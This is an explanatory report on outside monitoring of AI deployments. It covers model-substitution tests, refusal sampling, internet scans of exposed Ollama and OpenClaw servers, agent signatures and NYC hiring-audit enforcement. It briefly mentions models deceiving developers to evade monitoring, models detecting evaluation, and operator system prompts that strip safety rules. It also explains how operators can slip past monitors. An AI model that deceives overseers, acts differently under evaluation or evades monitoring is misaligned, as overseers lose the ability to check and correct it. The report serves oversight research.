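# Third-party monitoring of independently run AI deployments

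## Operators, shared standards and outside monitors

Third-party monitoring of AI deployments means checking from outside whether the organisations that run AI systems follow shared rules. It is needed largely because of how the technology spreads. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model (the numerical parameters that training produces), the model is called open-weight, and any company with enough hardware can run it and sell access under its name. A similar need arises when several laboratories sign the same safety commitments, or when many companies send software agents across the web.

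In this report, a deployment is an AI system in operation for the public, for customers or inside the organisation that runs it. The operator is the organisation that runs the deployment and decides how to configure it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and one company can be both. A shared standard is a rule or set of rules that applies to several operators through a promise, a contract, a technical convention or a law. An outside monitor checks whether an operator meets a shared standard, and is neither that operator nor under its control.

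Legal and technical texts use some of these words differently. In the EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "operator" also includes importers, distributors and product manufacturers. The Act's "provider" is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Engineers often use "provider" for a company that only hosts someone else's model.

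### Why separate operation makes checking hard

The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent test questions to six open-weight models at competing hosts, using a marketplace that let them choose which host answered each request. On multi-step maths, Llama-3.3-70B scored from 40% to 75% across eleven hosts whose prices differed sixfold. These percentages are rough because they come from short tests. In larger runs of 100 to 150 questions per task, many hosts of the same model scored nearly alike, but one deployment of Llama-3.3-70B scored close to the others on knowledge questions and much worse on multi-step reasoning. Neither price nor advertised numerical precision reliably identified the deployments that performed badly.

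A difference between hosts does not prove a violation, though. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists settings that honest hosts vary, usually without documenting them: the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is; cut-offs that exclude unlikely words; penalties on repetition; and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's text. A monitor has no single correct deployment to compare the others with.

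Each operator also keeps its own records, which is a separate difficulty. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps how information is divided after release among hosts, the companies that build applications, users, and the people affected by the system's use. Pooling that information faces legal obstacles, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST (2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may also block sharing. So a customer who splits a forbidden project across four hosts could leave a quarter of the records with each, and no host would see the whole project.

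Operators also change their systems without telling anyone. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. Prices barely changed, but the cheapest host of acceptable quality and availability changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases between the first and second rounds, and in 2 of 18 between the second and third. Hosts had left the market, limited their traffic or recovered from outages, and in some cases quality had dropped without notice. A test result therefore describes an endpoint only as it was on the date of the test. The developer of an open-weight model can do little about these problems, since it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

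### Four kinds of standard

An invented example makes the range of standards easier to see. Twelve companies host the same open-weight assistant, and all twelve have agreed to four rules:

1. Serve the named model.
2. Refuse a listed class of requests.
3. Report serious incidents within 15 days.
4. Keep agents inside systems they are authorised to use.

Rule 1 governs which model answers, rule 2 how the deployment behaves, rule 3 what the organisation does, and rule 4 where agents may act. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser or a command line.

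An operator can keep one of these rules while breaking another. A host can run the right weights and still break rule 2 if its system prompt switches the refusals off. Another host can swap in a cheaper model and still keep rule 2 by using a filter that blocks the listed requests before they reach the model. The rules also require different evidence. An outsider with a customer account can learn a good deal about rules 1 and 2 by sending requests, but can't learn that way whether the compliance department posted a report on time. Evidence of a straying agent is in the operator's logs and those of the systems the agent reached.

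### From a written sentence to a checkable one

None of the four rules can be checked as it stands. Someone has to decide who is covered, what the monitor observes, what result counts as a violation, and which exceptions apply. Poor choices can leave a rule with little effect. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-society group, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

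The table gives one possible checkable version of each rule. The wording is invented, like the twelve hosts.

| Rule | Who is covered | What the monitor observes | What counts as a violation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named model | Every endpoint sold under the assistant's name | Text returned to the monitor's requests | Text that fits no permitted configuration, by a test with a stated false-alarm limit | Listed settings for temperature, cut-offs, penalties and system prompts |
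| 2. Refusals | Every public endpoint, including fine-tuned versions | Replies to a confidential set of test requests | Usable help on more than 1 in 100 test requests | Customers the host has vetted in writing |
| 3. Incident reports | The host whose deployment was involved | The date the host learned of the incident and the date its report arrived | A report after day 15, or none | Near misses |
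| 4. Agents | The host's own agents, and customers' agents that use its tools | Connection logs at the host and at the system reached | Any attempt to log in or run commands without the system owner's permission | Reading public pages; security tests with the owner's consent |

Nearly all the difficulty with rule 1 lies in deciding which exceptions to allow. *API-TAIL* counts an endpoint as honest if at least one configuration in a set of legitimate ones could have produced its answers. It then requires a false-alarm rate, the probability of flagging a compliant deployment, of at most 10% on every honest endpoint tested. The model developer's own endpoint passed only because the set included repetition penalties. Without them, the test would have wrongly indicated that the developer was not serving its own model. The 10% limit is also loose when many hosts are checked. If all twelve hosts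 were honest and the tests independent, a round of checks at that rate would still flag at least one of them about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²).

Numerical precision is a harder case. Hosts can save money by storing the weights with fewer bits, but this may reduce accuracy, and it is unclear whether the result still counts as the named model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats the practice as a borderline form of cheating, and *API-TAIL* groups endpoints with roughly 4-bit weights separately from the plain honest ones. The drafters of rule 1 have to decide whether such endpoints comply, since a statistical test cannot settle that question.

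Rule 2 needs a threshold because a deployment can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. The drafters could treat any harmful answer as a violation or allow a certain rate of them, as the table does. Zero tolerance is easier to explain, but it makes the verdict depend on how many requests the monitor sends. A deployment that fails once in a thousand tries will pass most checks of a hundred requests and fail most checks of five thousand. Participants in the NIST workshops saw a need for agreed thresholds like this. They also complained that customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) to produce forbidden material and that many organisations do not look for this, so the table applies the rule to fine-tuned versions too.

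The drafters can borrow from legislation for rule 3, but the statutes differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares them. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is 2 days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers some events that haven't yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The EU wording probably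 doesn't cover such an event. SB 53's reporting duty falls on frontier developers, so a company that only hosts another firm's model may not have to report under it.

Even after the drafters choose a definition, they have to decide when the reporting clock starts and how to count incidents. The starting point matters because a host may learn of an incident late. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether harm that one model causes across many separate deployments is one incident or several. If a fault in the assistant's weights injures customers of five of the twelve hosts, rule 3 could require five reports or just one, and each host could assume that another had filed it.

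Rule 4 depends on what "authorised" means. A customer may tell an agent to collect data from a supplier's site when the supplier never agreed to it. Under the table, the system's owner decides what is authorised. This seems the safer reading, but it requires the monitor to find out what the owner allowed. Attribution is also difficult. Rao and colleagues describe identifiers for agents as neither standardised nor mature, so the log of the system that an agent entered may record the visit but not which of the twelve hosts ran the agent.

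### The chain from finding to correction

Even when a rule is checkable, the monitor has to find the deployment, observe it, judge the observation against the rule and report the result. Someone then has to correct the fault or penalise the operator. Product certifiers follow similar steps. The British standards body BSI describes conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are, or potentially are not, fulfilled. The draft ISO/IEC guide *Conformity assessment* (2025) divides the work into selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance.

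Suppose one of the twelve hosts breaks rule 1 by sending a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model. If that host sells only through a reseller under another brand, the monitor may never list it. If the monitor does list it, a small sample may miss the substituted answers. A sound finding may go to an inbox that nobody reads, or reach a host with no reason to act on it. Even if each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of violations would be corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

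Once a monitor has judged that something is wrong, it may not be obvious whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that a flaw in a model's programming interface affects the developer and every company that builds on it, and that nobody has settled whom the finder should tell. In the twelve-host case, the answer depends on where the fault lies. A bad system prompt concerns one host, while a fault in the weights concerns the developer and all twelve. On the last step, a participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

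### How outside monitoring differs from self-checks and release tests

Operators watch their own systems, and in law, "monitoring" often means this. Under the AI Act, providers carry out post-market monitoring themselves. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let providers evaluate whether their own systems still comply. An operator has far better access than any outsider, and a good outside monitor will want its logs. But Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that companies write their own tests and then "grade themselves". Even a scrupulous host also sees only its own deployment, so if twelve hosts had read rule 2 in twelve different ways, their honest self-checks would not reveal it.

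Monitoring, as used here, means checking a deployment repeatedly after release, which serves a different purpose from testing before release. Rao and colleagues note that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that outputs vary from run to run, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. The gap between testing and actual use is wider for an open-weight model because the developer tests the assistant in its own configuration, before any of the twelve hosts has chosen a system prompt or a precision. A single outside test after release can leave the same gap, and participants in the NIST workshops described third-party evaluations as often one-off events.

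The vocabulary is unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) found that people use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance interchangeably, and Rao and colleagues list the relation between monitoring and auditing as an open question. A workable distinction is that an audit is a structured examination with a scope and an end date, and a monitor may use audits as one of several methods.

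### Who the monitors are

Academic and company researchers do much of the published testing of endpoints. They usually have no more access than a paying customer, so they can check only the first two kinds of rules, but they don't need anyone's permission. Auditors can see more if the operator gives them access. The Center for Democracy and Technology reviews proposals that include independent verification organisations, which would certify models against specific claims, and outside assessors who would work inside AI companies.

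Civil-society groups are better placed to hear about harm than to measure models. For example, the AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and Sidhu and colleagues argue that such collections can reveal incidents that operators' own monitoring misses.

A model's developer knows which settings it intended and has an interest in checking hosts, since a bad host damages the model's reputation. But many developers also sell access themselves. If the assistant's developer were one of the twelve hosts, it would be monitoring eleven competitors, and someone else would have to check its own service.

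Infrastructure companies, such as marketplaces that route requests to hosts and networks that carry agents' traffic, can see many operators at once. He et al. mention platforms that already rank degraded hosts lower. These companies can also delist or block operators, but they earn money from the operators they would be policing.

Public bodies can compel providers to give them access. The AI Act provides for national market surveillance authorities and gives the European Commission a role in supervising general-purpose models. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, commented on draft EU rules that would extend the Commission's technical access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider grants its own employees. That would be far more access than a researcher with a customer account has.

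## Finding deployments and the people responsible for them

An outside monitor needs a list of deployments before it can say what share of them comply, because testing doesn't show how many deployments the rule covers. If a monitor tests the twelve hosts in the earlier example and catches one cheating, the cheating rate on its list is 1 in 12. If eight more companies sell the same assistant under other brands, the rate among all twenty could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 9 in 20. Some operators stay off a list because they have something to hide, so the missing hosts probably aren't a random sample.

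Two lists made independently can be used to estimate roughly how many deployments are missing from both, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose a marketplace lists 60 hosts of a model and a scan of the internet finds 50, of which 30 are also on the marketplace's list. The scan found half of the listed hosts, so its 50 are perhaps half of all hosts. That would make 100 hosts in total, and since the two lists together contain 80, about 20 would be missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the hosts missing from one list also tend to be missing from the other, which is likely when operators are hiding.

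### Registries and research indexes

The most direct way to list deployments is to require operators to register them. The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, and New York City's Local Law 35 requires a yearly report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. A registry entry can name a responsible organisation and a contact person, but the monitor depends on the operator to file it. According to City & State (2026), the State Comptroller's 2026 report on the city discussed its reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Agencies could be using more tools or reporting them more fully, and someone would have to inspect a sample of agencies to find out which.

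Researchers also compile indexes from public documents. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents and records what their developers disclose about each. Developers disclosed much more about what their products could do than about safety testing. They published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. An index like this gives a monitor a list of products and developers, but it can't show how many organisations run each product or how they have configured it.

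### What an internet scan finds

Scanning needs no cooperation from operators, but it works only on software that answers strangers. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a search for such machines by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, working with Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously. A scan of this kind goes roughly as follows:

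1. The scanner tries a large range of internet addresses on the port (the numbered channel) that the program normally uses, which for Ollama is 11434.
2. Where something answers, the scanner sends a web request and compares the reply with replies that the software is known to give.
3. It asks the server what it offers. An exposed Ollama server lists its models and whether they can call tools, and sometimes returns the system prompt as well.
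4. It looks up which company's network the address belongs to.
5. It repeats all this for weeks or months, because machines come and go.

Over 293 days, the two companies recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Of these hosts, 36% appeared exactly once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Some of the hosts that appeared once may be home machines counted again under a new address, since internet providers often reassign addresses.

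A monitor has to decide whether to calculate percentages from all the hosts or only the persistent group. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" system prompt that tells the model to drop its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of all the hosts, or 0.9% of the persistent group if all 201 belonged to it. Both percentages are minimums because the scan could read a prompt only where the server returned it.

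The same replies are relevant to the numerical-precision problem in rule 1. Formats that store weights with 4 bits made up 72% of those observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. If the drafters decided that a 4-bit copy no longer counts as the named model, most of the copies on these servers would fail.

### Why an address does not name an operator

An internet address belongs to a block that a network company controls, so the lookup in step 4 usually gives that company's name. In one classification, 56% of the Ollama hosts were on the kind of network that serves homes and offices. The internet provider knows which customer had the address on a given day, but it will rarely tell a researcher. For the other hosts, the lookup often leads to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of the hosts got no network label.

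A monitor that knows the customer's name may still not have found the operator. The customer could be a contractor, an employee running an experiment, or someone whose machine an intruder has taken over. Notifying the network company is often the only practical step. SentinelLABS points out that a cloud company can switch off a machine it rents out, but there is often no equivalent for a server in somebody's home.

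### Five counts of one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and other services. It spread quickly in early 2026, and several groups tried to count the copies that were reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number rose in less than a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure as 40,214 copies on 28,663 addresses, so a count of addresses would have been more than a quarter lower.

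By 12 February, SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000 OpenClaw agents exposed online (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). CyberDesserts, an independent blog, ran its own query on Censys data and got 63,070 for 31 March (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a reported figure of roughly 500,000 for about the same date, about eight times the blog's count.

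CyberDesserts reads the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 as a real fall of about 53%, caused by security warnings. That may be right, but the two numbers come from different companies' scans. Counts from Censys alone nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March, but the query changed during that time. A peak in February would fit all of these numbers except the 500,000, but nobody held the method constant, so the size of any fall is unknown.

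The number of copies a search finds depends heavily on the query. In January Censys searched for control pages whose titles contained either of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. The project had just changed its name for the second time in a week, so the search would have missed any copy with a new title. According to CyberDesserts, tools that recognise the software from other features of its reply find up to 1,000 times as many copies as tools that look only for its name.

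Scanners also miss every copy behind a tunnel, a relay that lets the owner connect without opening a port to the public. Censys notes that many owners reportedly use tunnels from the network company Cloudflare, and that no authoritative count of these exists. It therefore warns against reading much into its finding that at least 30% of the visible copies ran on Alibaba's cloud.

When an owner closes the port, scans no longer count the deployment, but the agent keeps running with the same permissions. This improves security, because strangers can no longer reach the agent. However, if a monitor can find deployments only by scanning, the easiest way for an owner to respond to a warning is to close the port, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from compliance.

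### Identifiers and signed requests

Agents could instead carry their operator's name. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up, for example, its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues compare these identifiers to those of aircraft, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of its type. Under rule 4 of the twelve-host example, such an identifier in the logs of a system that had been broken into would show which host to call.

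A plain label is easy to forge, though. Web crawlers have long identified themselves in a line of text called the user agent, and any program can put any text there. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces this unverified claim with a digital signature. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed location on its website. Its agent uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site being contacted, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a reference to the key. The site, or a network company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

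A valid signature shows that the sender held a particular web domain's secret key. Someone who copies a signature can reuse it only until it expires, and only at the site it was made for. But the signature doesn't show which model is running, which customer gave the instruction, or whether the agent is behaving well. If all twelve hosts sent their agents through one contractor that signed with its own key, the log would list the contractor instead of the hosts.

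Each site decides how to treat an unsigned agent. It may block the agent, slow it down, show it a puzzle meant for humans, or do nothing. An honest crawler that sites would otherwise mistake for an impostor therefore has good reason to sign. An agent that passes for a person using an ordinary browser may lose nothing by staying unsigned. A home internet connection makes passing easier because, as SentinelLABS notes, websites tend to trust such addresses as human. So the scheme is better at confirming the identity of cooperative operators than at exposing the others.

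### How visibility depends on where the agent runs

When an operator neither registers nor signs, a monitor has to rely on traces the deployment leaves. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes four hosting arrangements and the traces each produces. It bases this framework on published literature and expert interviews, and presents it as exploratory.

| Arrangement | Where the parts run | Who holds records | What an outsider may see |
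|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted, for an organisation's own use | On servers the organisation owns or rents, with a model reached through its provider | The operator, and the model provider unless the customer has switched logging off | Mistakes, such as an exposed dashboard or log file |
| Embedded in a software product | Inside a vendor's product, which may serve hundreds of client companies | The vendor, for all its clients; each client gets a filtered view of its own use | The vendor's general security record, and its list of software components if it publishes one |
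| Hybrid | Tools and memory on the operator's machines, reasoning at a model provider | The operator for actions, the model provider for requests | Connections to the model provider, given access to network data |
| Fully local | Everything on the operator's own hardware | The operator alone | Almost nothing, apart from traces in any public code the agent writes |

Monitors have fewer sources of evidence for the deployments further down the table. With a cloud-hosted agent, a public authority could in principle obtain records from the model provider if the operator refused. The vendor of an embedded agent can compare behaviour across clients, which no single client can do. In a hybrid arrangement, the model provider still receives the requests, but a record of which files the agent opened stays on the operator's machine. With a fully local agent, only the operator has evidence to provide.

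A researcher without legal powers starts with very little information about a cloud-hosted deployment, which Bollinger and colleagues call "almost entirely opaque" from outside. A hybrid deployment is slightly easier to investigate, because an agent that works normally still has to contact its model provider. Analysts can look for those connections in traffic data, but ordinary software developers produce so many of them that volume alone is weak evidence of an agent.

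Most of the Ollama servers belong in the last row of the table. SentinelLABS and Censys could see them only because their owners had opened them to the internet. The total of 175,108 is therefore a count of exposed local servers, and it can't be used to work out how many local servers work as intended.

### When operators decide whether a rule covers them

Even with a complete list of organisations, a monitor can struggle to tell which deployments a rule covers if each organisation decides for itself whether the rule applies. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an example. It requires employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

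The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. There is no central register of audits, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply.

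In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance a few months after the law took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Then 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

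The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator can't interpret a missing document without knowing who is covered. The share of covered employers that met the duty to publish could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 with reports did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

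The audits that employers published may also have more favorable results than those they withheld. Of 386 published impact ratios (a group's selection rate or score divided by that of the highest group), only nine fell below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer might well prefer a fine of at most $1,500 a day to publishing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit.

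The city did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

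According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took those 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them, and could not have included any that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

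The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were very unlikely to find any. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking powers to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department has since gained a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes it as stepping up enforcement, including on AI-driven decisions.

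More inspectors would help, but they would still have to guess whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. The law could require a filing from every employer above a certain size, including those that claim to use no covered tool. A missing filing would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the claimed exemptions. The law could also define coverage by something outsiders can see. Rule 1 in the twelve-host example, for instance, applies to every endpoint sold under the assistant's name, whether or not the host thinks the rule covers it.

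## Testing a deployment through its public interface

A monitor with an ordinary customer account can send requests to a deployment and examine the answers. In the twelve-host example, the answers are direct evidence of whether the deployment follows rule 2, since it either refused a forbidden request or helped with it. Rule 1 is harder to check because the monitor must work out which model wrote the answers from the text alone.

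### How many forbidden requests to send

Suppose a deployment gives usable help on a share p of forbidden requests, and its response to one request doesn't depend on the others. The probability that it refuses all n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the monitor catches at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this probability is about 95%.

If the deployment refuses all 300 requests, its failure rate is unlikely to be 1% or more, because a deployment with a rate that high would refuse them all at most about 5% of the time. The rate may still be above zero. A deployment that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of refusing all 300, and the monitor would need to send about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

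A single failure doesn't show that a host has broken rule 2 either, since the table's version of the rule allows help on up to 1 in 100 test requests. Under a literal reading, the monitor would flag a host at the fourth failure in 300 requests. It would then flag a deployment whose true failure rate is exactly 1% about 35% of the time, by chance. Waiting for seven failures would reduce this to about 3%, but the monitor would then miss a deployment with a true failure rate of 2% about 61% of the time.

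The power of a test is the probability that it flags a deployment that violates the standard. With a fixed number of requests, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power. Sending more requests can improve both. If the monitor sends 3,000 requests and flags any deployment with at least 40 failures, it would wrongly flag the 1% deployment less than 5% of the time and catch the 2% deployment more than 99% of the time.

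These figures apply only to requests like the ones the monitor sent. If the 300 requests are rewordings of ten questions, they provide much less information than 300 separate questions would. A clean result in English may not hold in other languages or in long conversations. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is usable help. If the judge wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as help, a deployment that never helps will appear to be at the limit.

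### Why honest hosts give different answers

For rule 1, the monitor can't rely on the model name a provider displays. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service? (2026)*, a measurement study of hosted open-weight models, points out that this name does not prove which weights the provider runs. An obvious check is to compare the endpoint's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed this idea in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and measures, position by position, how similar they are. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources should resemble each other about as closely as answers from the same source. According to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama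 models.

However, a difference is easy to find even when nobody has swapped the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model and distinguished the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs. It attributes the differences to numerical precision and the low-level code that runs the calculations.

System prompts can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt on five open-weight models, using a single blank space, a one-sentence instruction, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Model Equality Testing flagged 10 of the 15 comparisons, all false alarms because the weights had not changed. The blank space alone triggered a false alarm for three of the five models. Hidden prompts and altered templates appear to be common. Judging by the hosts' input token counts, 44% of 75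 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter departed from the model's official template.

Hardware and serving software also affect a model's behaviour. *DiFR* (2025) found that the behaviour of Qwen3-30B-A3B shifted most when the researchers changed the program that ran it, and noticeably when they moved it to an older type of graphics processor. Two smaller models were much more stable. Despite these shifts, *DiFR*'s own verification methods detected 4-bit weights in every set-up.

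Ordinary bugs can cause much larger differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. On 4,000 requests, the model developer's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, and the engineer's installation made 218. The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer. It also mishandled empty messages and rejected some tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After repairs, the installation's total rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). A customer would have had good reason to suspect that the installation was running the wrong weights, although it was running the right ones throughout.

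The permitted configurations in rule 1 are meant to allow for such differences, but if the list is too long, a cheap substitute may be mistaken for one of them. Customers may not be able to judge quality from the size of a deviation either. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little detectable association, among hosts of DeepSeek models, between its two measures of deviation from a trusted reference and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions.

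### Scoring answers with the claimed model

*API-TAIL*, the October 2026 company preprint that supplied the false-alarm limit for rule 1, tests a deployment against a range of permitted configurations. The monitor needs its own copy of the weights, but only the returned text from the host. The method relies on honest settings and partial substitution affecting a batch of answers differently. Changing the temperature or adding a penalty shifts all the answers somewhat. If a host sends a tenth of its traffic to another model, most answers stay the same and a few become very unusual for the claimed model.

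The test has four steps:

1. The monitor runs each returned answer through its own copy of the model. For every token, the model gives a probability q at temperature T, and the token's surprisal is s = −log q. The model's probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². Adding over all the tokens in the answer gives the score z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).
2. The monitor doesn't know the host's temperature, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the value T̂ at which the scores of all N answers add up to as close to zero as possible, that is, the T that minimises |Σz(T)|.
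3. It counts the answers that are still very unusual at that temperature: K = the number of answers with z(T̂) > 3.
4. It compares K with a threshold τ. To set τ, the monitor generates answers with its own copy under each permitted configuration and simulates many honest audits. For each configuration, it finds the 95th percentile of K. The largest of these percentiles is τ, and the monitor flags the endpoint if K > τ.

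Suppose a 30-token answer has a total expected surprisal of 24 and a total variance of 16. If its actual total surprisal is 40, then z = (40 − 24)/√16 = 4, and the answer counts towards K.

For answers that the model wrote at temperature T, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, in which about 1 value in 740 exceeds 3. A batch of 200 such answers should then contain about 0.3 with z above 3. The calibrated thresholds were much higher, between 5 and 8 answers in 200. One reason is that penalties and system prompts change the text in ways that no single temperature can match.

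Step 2 contributes much of the test's power. When the company also tried the test with a fixed temperature, the threshold had to allow for every permitted temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four set-ups tested (two models, each with two styles of request).

### What API-TAIL detected and missed

The company collected 143,955 answers through OpenRouter. It counted 26 endpoints as plain honest ones, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. False-alarm rates were close to zero at most of these endpoints, and the highest was 6.9%, at one Gemma endpoint.

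The table shows the test's power when a host sends 10% of its traffic to a substitute and the monitor sends 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the host's default settings, which a typical customer would use.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
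|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

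Models from other families were easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model was the hardest. When that release came from its developer's platform, the test detected it in long answers at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic diverted. The same release from an outside host was much easier to detect, so how a host runs the substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks.

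An audit of 200 requests cost between 0.7 and 15.5 US cents in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Auditing larger models would cost more, since the monitor has to run its own copy. *Ventor-QTest* notes that the smallest installation the official Kimi K2 guide gives for one common configuration needs 16 processors.

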